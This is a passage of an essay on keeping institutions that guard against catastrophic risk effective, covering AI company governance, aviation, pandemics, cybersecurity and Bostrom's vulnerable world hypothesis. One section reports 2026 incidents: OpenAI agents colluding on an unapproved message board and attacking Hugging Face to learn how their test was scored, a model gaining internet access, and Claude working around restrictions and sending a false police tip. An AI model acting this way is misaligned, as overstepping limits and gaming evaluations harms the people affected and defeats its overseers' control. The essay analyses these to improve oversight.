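This is partly because the United States separates crash investigators from the people who make the rules. The National Transportation Safety Board, fully independent since 1975, can blame the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) without blaming itself. It can't force the FAA to act, but the government must answer its recommendations publicly. Since 1976, pilots and controllers have also been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. Somebody who promptly reports an unintentional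 violation can usually avoid a penalty, so people report many errors that harmed nobody.

Incentives also help, because a pilot who ignores a danger is likely to die of it and an airline that crashes loses customers. Crashes are visible, and until recently they were common enough to keep everyone's attention, but each was small enough that the industry survived to learn from it. A guardian against AI catastrophe would lack much of this help. It would have to learn almost entirely from near misses, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents that METR investigated, and it would need companies to report them.

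Even aviation regulation has lapsed. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had left much of the work of certifying the plane to Boeing's own employees, and a congressional investigation found in 2020 that it had delegated too much. This is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. It can happen without bribery, because the company has more engineers and knows the product better, and over time the regulator comes to see the problem as the company does. The imbalance between governments and AI developers is, if anything, larger.

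In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that helicopters and airliners had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other there more than 15,000 times in just over three years before the collision. Flights continued despite these warnings, as shuttle flights had despite warnings about the seals. Aviation is distinctive because its lapses have been local and outsiders were able to find the cause.

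### Companies founded to protect the public

Some AI developers began as guardians themselves. OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would advance AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its 2018 charter, it promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm to raise money for computing, and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. In October 2025 it restructured and replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares.

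OpenAI's stated mission changed too. For several years its tax filings described AI that "safely benefits humanity", but the filing for 2024 left out "safely" and the phrase about financial return. The missing word is weaker evidence than it looks, since the short mission statement in the 2018 charter didn't include it either. The company's investors matter more, because they bought shares on the promise of large profits and a long halt would hurt them.

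The best-known test of a protective board also comes from OpenAI, whose directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he was back four days later, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. The episode shows that a board with full legal authority could lose to people who had none, because they could leave and take the company's value with them. But an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not a safety concern, had led to the firing, so the episode doesn't show what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous model.

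On paper, the 2025 structure is stronger in one respect than many critics had feared. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the business but can appoint and remove all of the business's directors. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, though, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is partly outside this overlap because he serves only on the foundation's board, as is Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026 and observes the company's meetings without a vote. In ordinary cases, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe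 enough to release.

Anthropic chose a different design. It is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh the public interest as well as profit, and in 2023 it created a Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose some of them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Since it sold shares to the public in November 2026, power has been divided like this:

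| Who | Main power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | Has no vote on other shareholder matters |
| The seven founders, through one special share | Cast 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | The share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained in the group for 90 days |
| Holders of ordinary shares | Cast the other 49.9% | Can't outvote the founders |
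| Employees | Vote on a few specified matters | Have no say on most others |

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before the sale, sets out most of this. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the filing also states that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They can pick directors and give advice. If they thought a model too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade the directors, or replace them and hope the new ones acted in time. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement to refer such a decision to the board.

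A guardian institution may lack in practice the board majority it has on paper. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that in early October, one of the four board seats allotted to the trust had been empty since a director resigned in May. The trust had therefore chosen only three of the six sitting directors, and under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie. The five-month vacancy may have had an innocent explanation, but a guardian that expected to need its majority would presumably have filled the seat sooner.

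It is also unclear whether the trust could survive a determined attempt to remove it. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it under unpublished terms. In the charter of early October, loops found no such override but noted that the trust's agreement was still secret. Later that month, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concluded from the filing that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. The trust would then be better able to resist outside investors than the people who build the models. Employees would be an imperfect check, since many of them own stock, and OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive in 2023.

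Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, points out that the founders' control is temporary, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, once the founders' share is gone, the board will split into three groups serving three-year terms, which would make it hard for outsiders to take over quickly. The trust would then matter much more than it does today.

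The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust choose their own successors, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that they can renew their one-year terms without limit. This protects them from investors, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to correct them if their idea of the mission drifts. The Ford Foundation's trustees also choose their successors, and in 1976 Henry Ford II resigned from its board, complaining that the foundation had lost sight of the capitalism that paid for it. The trust's current trustees are a global health executive, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. None made their name in AI safety, which supports Mowshowitz's description of the trust as a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

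The cost of stopping has grown. Zinner puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 30. The sale raised enough cash to cover that first year. Beyond that, directors who wanted to hold back a model would have to explain how the company would pay its bills without the revenue. They might still hold it back, but the company's founding documents can't reduce the cost of doing so.

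### From panic to neglect

A guardian that keeps its purpose still needs money and political support from people who may have stopped thinking about the danger. In his 1972 essay "Up and Down with Ecology", the economist Anthony Downs described how public interest fades in what he called the issue-attention cycle. At first, a problem interests only experts. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident that the problem can be solved. People gradually learn what a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the present arrangement. They get discouraged or bored, and their attention shifts to a newer problem. Downs added that agencies and programs created during the alarm often survive it, so temporary public attention can still do lasting good.

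Spending on pandemic preparedness follows the pattern closely. In 2017 an international working group set up by the World Bank described a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments spend heavily during an outbreak and lose interest when it ends. The group estimated that most countries could prepare adequately for about $0.50 to $1.50 per person per year, but the world was unprepared when Covid-19 arrived three years later.

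Covid raised alarm about pandemics, but funding to guard against them then began to fall. In 2022 the World Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that poorer countries needed another $10.5 billion a year from abroad to prepare for pandemics. The Pandemic Fund, created that year to help fill the gap, started with about $2 billion in total. WHO's budget for 2026 and 2027 is $4.2 billion, about a fifth less than originally planned. The United States, historically its largest donor, left the organization in January 2026. In August 2025 the American government had begun winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type that had been quickest to develop against Covid.

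Governments adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, by 124 votes to none with 11 abstentions. Under its central bargain, countries would quickly share samples of dangerous pathogens, and participating drug companies would make up to a fifth of their vaccines and treatments available to WHO during a pandemic. But negotiators left the details to an annex due in May 2026, and the agreement couldn't open for signature without it. After that, 60 countries would have to ratify. Even on schedule, the first signatures would have come more than six years after Covid appeared. The agreement also gives WHO no power to make countries comply, so it would have to rely largely on them choosing to do so.

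### Why voters reward the rescue

Politicians who neglect disaster preparation may be right that voters won't reward it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, 2009) compared American disaster spending with presidential election results, county by county. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation before one. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparation saved about $15 in later damage. During the period they studied, the federal government spent around $3 billion a year on relief and about $200 million on preparation.

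The $15 figure is an average over a small budget, and the government presumably funded some of the best projects first, so a tenfold increase in spending wouldn't save fifteen times its cost. Even if the figure is several times too high, preparation still saves more than it costs, yet elections don't reward it. The voters' behavior is partly understandable, because a family can see a relief check but can't see the flood that a drainage project prevented, and can't easily tell whether the project was any good.

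A guardian institution that succeeds leaves little evidence that it was needed. Suppose a danger would have a 2% chance of causing a disaster each year if nobody controlled it, and a guardian cuts that to 0.2%. The chance of ten years without a disaster is then about 98%, compared with 100% if the danger was imaginary. A citizen who began with even odds that the danger was real should still put them at about even after such a decade. But by then the citizen has paid ten years of taxes, and the people who remember the original alarm are ten years older.

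Cutting a guardian institution's budget looks right at first. If the chance of disaster without the guardian is 2% a year, there is about a 90% chance that nothing happens in the next five years, which is longer than most governments last. Meanwhile, whoever made the cut can point to the savings. With AI, the danger might also be growing because training gets cheaper, so the guardian would need more money during the same quiet years when people doubt it is worth funding.

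### Ways to keep a guardian awake

Fixed funding is meant to keep an institution's budget from depending on voters' attention. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. This funding continues when the public loses interest, but it gives the regulator a stake in the industry's health, which can encourage capture. Money that a legislature promises in advance is less secure, because a later legislature can take it back. The American health care law of 2010 set up a prevention fund worth $15 billion over ten years, and in 2012 Congress cut $6.25 billion from the fund's future budgets, mainly to help pay doctors. It would be harder for a legislature to take money from an endowment it didn't control, though the trustees could stray from the endowment's purpose.

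A good drill can show whether an institution still works when no real emergency has tested it. In 2015, government testers carrying mock weapons and explosives got past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Safe flights would not have revealed this failure. Tests that people expect are less useful, as the cheating in Montana showed. Drills also help only if somebody acts on the results. In 2019 the US health department ran a flu pandemic exercise called Crimson Contagion. It showed that agencies didn't know who was in charge and that the country couldn't make enough protective equipment. Covid arrived within months, before anyone had fixed either problem.

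Agencies that do the same job can catch each other's mistakes if they are independent. If one inspector misses 10% of violations, two who work independently will both miss only 1%. In a 2004 article on guarding nuclear sites, Sagan warned that people relax when they know someone else is also watching. If each inspector began to miss 40%, the pair would miss 16%, more than the 10% that one diligent inspector misses. Inspectors may also share training, software or friends in the industry, which can lead them to miss the same violations. Aviation avoids part of this problem by giving its agencies different jobs, so that investigators gain credit for finding what regulators missed.

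A sunset review makes a program expire unless lawmakers renew it, which forces them to ask whether it still works. This is risky for an institution that guards against rare disasters, because if lawmakers forget to renew it, it ends just as if they had decided to end it. The American program that inspected security at some 3,200 high-risk chemical plants expired in July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to renew it, but one senator's objection blocked quick passage in the Senate. Keeping the review but letting the program continue unless lawmakers vote to end it would be safer. That rule makes obsolete agencies harder to close, but this seems acceptable if wrongly closing one could be irreversible.

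Automated monitoring can keep counting breaches after people have become bored with them or used to them. Software could have flagged the helicopters near Reagan airport years before the collision, though the flag would have helped only if someone had to respond to it. But automation can speed the loss of human skill. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that an automatic system takes over the routine work through which operators learn and leaves them the rare emergencies, which are the hardest part of the job.

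Monitors can also be wrong. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, knew the system well enough to doubt it and correctly judged the report a false alarm. AI monitors would be more capable than that system, but their values might drift like those of the AI-run institutions that Finnveden and colleagues described, and copies of one model could all miss the same thing. People would need regular practice at inspecting without AI, partly on planted violations, and a legislature looking for savings would find that practice easy to cut.

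## What cybersecurity, disease control and crime show about risks managed without end

Nobody expects police forces, health services or computer security teams to finish their work. The dangers they control would grow again if they stopped, yet some have shrunk enormously. These fields show how well people can manage problems they can't permanently solve. Casper expects AI safety to be a similar struggle, and *AI as Normal Technology* proposes relying on similar layers of defense.

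### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use, for example to read private files. The contest between attackers and defenders doesn't end because programmers keep writing code, and new code brings new mistakes. If a company adds 100 vulnerabilities a month to its software and fixes each one after six months on average, about 600 are open at any time. Fixing them twice as fast would cut that to 300, but the number would reach zero only if people stopped making mistakes or stopped changing the software.

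Publishing a flaw helps defenders fix it but also shows attackers where to look. On November 8, 2026, VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, catalogued a batch of flaws in OpenEMR. An estimated 100,000 providers use this medical-records software. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that within 24 hours, attackers began using five of the flaws against decoy systems VulnCheck had set up.

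VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new flaws by November 13, more than twice the total for 2025 (Cornelißen, *100.000 CVEs*, 2026). It thinks researchers found most of them with the help of AI (Loupia, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, 2026). But organizations have also been clearing backlogs and checking software that few people had examined before (APNIC, *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch*, 2026).

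The share of published flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, or 1,363 flaws so far in 2026, but a steady share of a doubled total means twice as many exploited flaws. Google's much narrower count rose from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in the first eight months of 2026, according to *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026). The people who run Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, refuse to divide exploited flaws by published ones, because the number of published flaws has grown partly because more organizations are now allowed to register them. Attackers have also become faster. VulnCheck's median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

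Fixing has not kept up with finding. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its Claude models have found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. On November 2 it stood like this:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
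| Fixed | 629 |

More than half of the reports went to maintainers without the outside check. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes, fewer than Anthropic's 629. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that VulnCheck counted only the ledger entries marked as fixed, while Anthropic counted every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. By VulnCheck's count, Anthropic added 11,813 findings but only 15 fixes in the eight weeks before November 2. Most of the ledger's detailed entries date from those weeks, so maintainers had little time to act on them, and the share fixed should rise.

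Maintainers are often volunteers, and false alarms use up their time. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, went through 34 of Anthropic's reports. He found that 19 described no vulnerability and confirmed six as minor vulnerabilities.

### Whether AI favors the defender in the long run

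Defenders can examine their code before they release it, while an attacker has to find something they missed. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026), who runs Google's cloud security business, expects programmers eventually to build AI checks into the writing of software, which would make code harder to exploit than ever, but expects a dangerous transition first. In *Significant raise of reports*, rgmoore (2026), a reader of the Linux news site LWN, found plausible another reader's suspicion that people were reporting bugs faster than programmers were writing them. If so, the increase in reports comes partly from an old backlog that will run out. Of 442 flaws Claude found, VulnCheck knew of only two that anyone had exploited.

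Some experimental evidence also favors the defenders. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites 23 contests in which AI agents attacked and defended computer systems. The defenders patched 54.3% of the flaws, while the attackers got in 28.3% of the time. But the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers counted a defense as successful only if it kept the system running and stopped every intrusion.

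The argument that AI favors attackers rests mostly on what happens after someone finds a flaw. Ellis (2026), in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, describes an airport computer still running Windows XP because other software on it depends on something older than the iPhone. An attacker's AI doesn't have to wait for a committee to approve a change. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI can also make small or unusual targets worth attacking for the first time. Leading models can already break into a well-protected network that nobody is actively defending.

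AI may speed up the repairs as well, but it isn't yet good at them. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked two leading models to fix six serious flaws under various conditions. The models rarely produced a complete fix that left the rest of the program working as before. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites research suggesting that adding a new flaw to a project under the guise of a repair costs about a thousandth as much as defending against such an attack.

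Giving attackers and defenders the same AI might still shift the balance between them. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models attackers who multiply while a flaw is open, and defenders who must discover the flaw before they can patch it. In its numerical example, AI makes patching faster, but discovery can't keep up with the attackers, and the expected number of attacks goes from finite to infinite. The example shows that this can happen, but not how likely it is.

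The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves open whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. In the long run, defenders will most plausibly have the advantage at organizations that check new code with AI and install fixes automatically, which large technology companies can afford to do. Hospitals and small manufacturers with old equipment could stay exposed for many years. Both groups will have to keep defending their systems indefinitely.

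### Diseases that come back

Bacteria adapt to the drugs people use against them. An antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria, so any resistant ones have less competition and spread. Mary Barber, a bacteriologist at a London hospital, found that the share of staphylococcus infections resistant to penicillin, among those she tested, rose from 14% in 1946 to 38% in 1947 and 59% in 1948.

Most resistance spreads more slowly than that. Suppose that 1% of infections resist a new drug, and that the ratio of resistant to treatable infections grows by 25% a year. The resistant share will be about 9% after ten years, 47% after twenty and 89% after thirty. If doctors prescribe the drug more carefully and cut that growth to 12.5%, the share will reach half after 39 years instead of 21. Careful use therefore delays resistance, but infections stay treatable only if somebody develops another drug before the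 old one fails. An international study in *The Lancet* estimated in 2024 that resistance had directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021.

A disease can also return because people stop protecting themselves. Someone with measles would infect roughly 15 others if nobody were immune. When 95% of people are immune, each case leads to 0.75 new ones on average and an outbreak dies out. At 90%, each case leads to 1.5 and the outbreak grows. Canada eliminated measles in 1998 but lost that status in November 2025, after the virus had circulated there for a year.

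Even so, the overall record is very good. In the United States, infectious diseases killed 797 of every 100,000 people in 1900 and 36 in 1980. The rate then climbed to 63 by 1995, largely because of AIDS, which doctors had not known about in 1980. A long decline in a managed risk doesn't guarantee that the next threat will resemble earlier ones.

### Smallpox as a partial exception

Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century before it was eradicated. The virus had no animal host, nearly everyone who caught it developed a visible rash, and a single vaccination protected people for years. Health workers could therefore find each outbreak and vaccinate everyone around it. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in May 1980.

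In 1978, Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, caught smallpox and died. She worked above a laboratory that was studying the virus, but nobody established for certain how it reached her. Governments later confined the known stocks to two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. Yet in 2014, staff at a US government research campus found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom, two of which still held live virus.

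Destroying every vial of smallpox virus would no longer rule out the disease's return. In 2018, researchers in Canada published the method they had used to make horsepox, a related virus, from synthetic DNA. Most countries also stopped vaccinating against smallpox decades ago, so if the virus escaped today, people would have far less immunity than in 1978.

The risk from smallpox has almost ended. Nobody has caught it since 1978, and the worldwide campaign against it has shrunk to guarding two laboratories, storing vaccine and checking who orders certain DNA. AI lacks most of the features that made this possible. A dangerous model can be stored on a hard drive with no outward sign, and inspectors cannot reliably show that they have found every copy.

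### Fewer murders, but still police

The criminologist Manuel Eisner put England's homicide rate in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries at about 23 per 100,000 people a year. The rate is now about 1. The medieval figure is rough, and modern surgeons save many victims who would once have died, but most of the fall came before surgery could have made much difference.

The decline also came before modern policing. The English rate was already down to about 2 when London got its first professional police force in 1829. Historians attribute the decline more to stronger states, whose courts gave people another way to settle disputes, and to a slow change in manners that made men less ready to fight over an insult.

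Police still limit the crime that remains. When officers in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo stopped work in February 2017, their union counted more than 100 killings in the first week, compared with the usual 20 or so. Aaron Chalfin and colleagues estimated in 2022 that an American city prevents about one homicide a year for every 10 to 17 officers it adds. Homicides in the United States rose by almost 30% in 2020, and the rate took about four years to come back down.

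AI developers might likewise become less willing to take reckless risks, and inspectors could deal with those who still took them. That would be a large improvement, but societies can live with a low homicide rate because one murderer usually kills very few people.

### When a failure can't be survived

Computer security firms, epidemiologists and detectives learn from break-ins, outbreaks and murders that have already happened. Bostrom argued in 2002 that we cannot learn to manage existential risks this way. Casper thinks an AI catastrophe would probably come from people who ignored the best safety practices of their time. But in engineering, those practices come largely from earlier accidents, and the same knowledge may not exist for AI when people first need it.

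Existential risks also demand a higher standard of success. Cybersecurity manages its ordinary risks tolerably well, but the same performance against existential ones would be a disaster. Suppose each of the 1,363 flaws that attackers exploited in 2026 had carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Those flaws alone would have created a risk of about 1.4% that year, and at that annual rate humanity would have only about a one in four chance of lasting a century.

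One reply is that AI disasters may come in many sizes, so that people learn from small ones before a large one arrives. Suppose every tenfold increase in deaths makes a disaster four times rarer. There are almost seven tenfold increases between 1,000 deaths and 8 billion, so only about one in 14,000 of the disasters that killed at least 1,000 people would kill everyone. If each increase made disasters only twice as rare, the figure would be one in 120, and many smaller disasters could still serve as warnings.

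This is a reasonable guess about misuse, because terrorists vary in skill and luck. It is less convincing for an AI that aims to take control. If such a system hid that aim until it could succeed, as Kokotajlo warns, its failures might nearly all be either minor or total.

People also have to change what they do after a warning. Suppose the next serious incident has a 10% chance of being unrecoverable. If humanity learns enough from each incident it survives to halve that chance for the next one, it has an 81% chance of surviving them all. If each incident lowers the chance of the next being unrecoverable by only a tenth, humanity's chance of surviving them all falls to 36%. If nobody learns anything and the incidents keep coming, one will eventually be unrecoverable.

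### How developers responded to the warnings of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unapproved message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Axios reported in August that the company would pause some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks.

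In September, a research model at OpenAI gained limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes the changes the company made. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, OpenAI's strongest models keep testing the containment, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

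In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic judged the overall harm minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

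Both companies therefore changed how they work within months, and OpenAI twice gave up some training time to do it, which is evidence of learning. But the September incident suggests that OpenAI's response to the July attack had been too narrow, and both pauses were short. The company released a new flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. These responses also came soon after an alarm, which is when a cycle of panic and neglect would produce the most effort.

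Governments have changed less. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November, but Transformer, a publication on AI policy, found in early December that Congress had enacted none of the three major proposals before it for regulating frontier AI.

Axios reported on November 24 that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. Holding back a finished model for a year while rivals sold theirs would cost far more than an eleven-day pause, and would be much stronger evidence that the companies had learned from the warnings.

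## Whether new catastrophic technologies eventually stop appearing

Even if people learned to control AI, they would still have to deal with later dangerous technologies. Christiano argues for lasting coordination on the assumption that another destructive technology will follow AI. The danger could still end if there were no more such technologies left to invent, or if people developed effective defenses against all of them.

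### An urn with no way to put balls back

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck.

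To illustrate a catastrophic technology, Nick Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A real nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In the imagined world, the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could have kept quiet, but others would have had the same idea. A ban on nuclear physics would have led physicists to speculate about the reason for it. Once the secret got out, hundreds of cities would have been in danger, because the world's billions of people probably include hundreds who would destroy a city.

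Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing highly illegal acts, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

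Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if no invention ever threatened extinction. He leaves open whether it is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable:

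| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few people who want mass destruction can cause it | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Policing that stops them beforehand |
| 2a | Powerful states have reasons to use a devastating technology | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation | Global governance |
| 2b | Many people each do slight damage for private gain | Global warming of 15°C or more | Global governance and ordinary regulation |
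| 0 | An invention has a hidden danger that even careful people miss | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, if everyone exercises it |

AI could create more than one of these types of vulnerability. Bostrom cites a race to superintelligence as an example of Type 2a, because the leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to a more reckless competitor. A cheap model that helped anyone make a plague would be Type 1.

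Hidden dangers are hard to rule out by calculation. Physicists correctly calculated before the first nuclear test that the explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. But they predicted a yield of 6 megatons for a 1954 test that produced 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb wouldn't contribute.

### Policing everyone

Halting all invention would stop new catastrophic technologies from appearing, but Bostrom thinks this is unrealistic and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He favors slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This can shorten the time between the development of a weapon and its defense, but it isn't enough if the defense is much harder to develop.

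Even if making people more peaceful halved the number willing to use a new weapon, the risk of devastation would fall by much less than half. Suppose 1,200 people would use the weapon, and each could kill between one million and eight billion people, with every doubling in that range equally likely. At the bottom of the range, they would kill 1.2 billion people in total, or 15% of humanity, which is the threshold for devastation here. Halving their number would prevent devastation only if each could kill fewer than two million people. That is the lowest of the thirteen doublings, so the risk would fall by about 8%. Bostrom estimates a reduction of 5% or 10%.

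He concludes that a general defense would need both extremely effective policing and strong global governance. As an example of such policing, he imagines everybody wearing a device with cameras and microphones, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". Software would watch the recordings and alert an officer to anything suspicious. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

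Bostrom grants that such a system would be very useful to a tyrant, and adds that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. He suggests that designers could require several independent parties to consent before the system operated, and that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a harsher one begun in a crisis. He doesn't judge whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. A later LessWrong essay, *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, objects that empowering a global government would probably raise existential risk overall.

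Bostrom also considers waiting to build a system of surveillance and global governance until a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys civilization, comes into view. But the system would take many years to build, and the warning might come only days or hours ahead. The nuclear arms race gives little reason to expect governments to act quickly once they see a danger, since decades of fear led to only limited disarmament.

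In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) takes the hypothesis seriously but would be extremely hesitant to accept surveillance as a remedy. He asks whether people could design surveillance that suppresses catastrophic risks and still protects liberty, perhaps by giving outsiders with different motives a role in running it. He thinks there is a lot of room for improvement because most past systems served the regimes that built them.

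Bostrom's point about timing is a good reason to prepare early, but it also supports narrower measures, such as tracking laboratory equipment and screening staff, which he suggests starting with. Universal surveillance would also have to work almost perfectly for as long as the weapon remained easy to make, and few institutions have stayed that alert for even a few decades.

### Whether the dangers run out

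Surveillance might be needed only temporarily if discovery eventually ended. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* describes another of Bostrom's ideas, that humanity will eventually obtain every capability the laws of physics allow if research continues. Technological maturity is the point at which productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. If only finitely many capabilities exist, new dangers must eventually stop appearing.

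Nielsen expects that people will never discover most possible technologies, because there are far too many arrangements of matter to try. For example, with 20 kinds of amino acid to choose from, there are about 10³⁹⁰ possible proteins that are 300 amino acids long, but the observable universe contains only around 10⁸⁰ atoms.

This objection is weaker than the number of possible proteins makes it seem. Most of those proteins would do nothing of interest, and many of the rest would do the same things. The number of distinct ways to cause a catastrophe could therefore be small even if the number of possible objects is enormous. But a civilization could come close to the highest possible productivity without having found every weapon, so reaching maturity wouldn't guarantee that no dangerous discoveries remained.

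Suppose only ten dangerous technologies remain to be discovered, and each has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe when it first appears. Humanity would have a 60% chance of surviving all ten discoveries. If each technology then left behind a risk of 0.01% a year, the combined risk would be about 0.1% a year, and the survivors would have only a 37% chance of lasting another thousand years. Even with no new dangers, the old ones would be enough to destroy humanity eventually. Whether the risk period ends therefore depends on whether people can defend against every dangerous technology they have discovered.

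### Attack and defense when everything is known

Technological maturity would help defenders because they could prepare for every known weapon, and attackers couldn't get ahead of them by inventing another. Some defenses on Shulman's list, such as air barriers and sterilization, would also work against germs nobody had seen before. Defenders would probably have far more resources than any group trying to destroy the world.

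The danger a technology poses also depends on what else people have. Nielsen's example is fire, which is much easier to deal with when people have fire-resistant materials, firefighting equipment and laws about their use.

Spreading to other planets would protect humanity against disasters confined to one planet. Thorstad agrees that asteroids or supervolcanoes are extremely unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. But Ord estimates the existential risk from natural causes over the next century at 1 in 10,000 and the total existential risk at 1 in 6, so removing the natural risk would barely change the total.

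One argument that technology favors attack over defense is that destruction can be cheap. Nielsen calculates that the energy in a one-kiloton nuclear explosion would cost about $50,000 if bought as electricity, and that a large American bomb costs even less per kiloton, roughly $8,000. The difficulty of making plutonium and enriched uranium protects people from nuclear terrorism, but other powerful weapons may not require such scarce ingredients.

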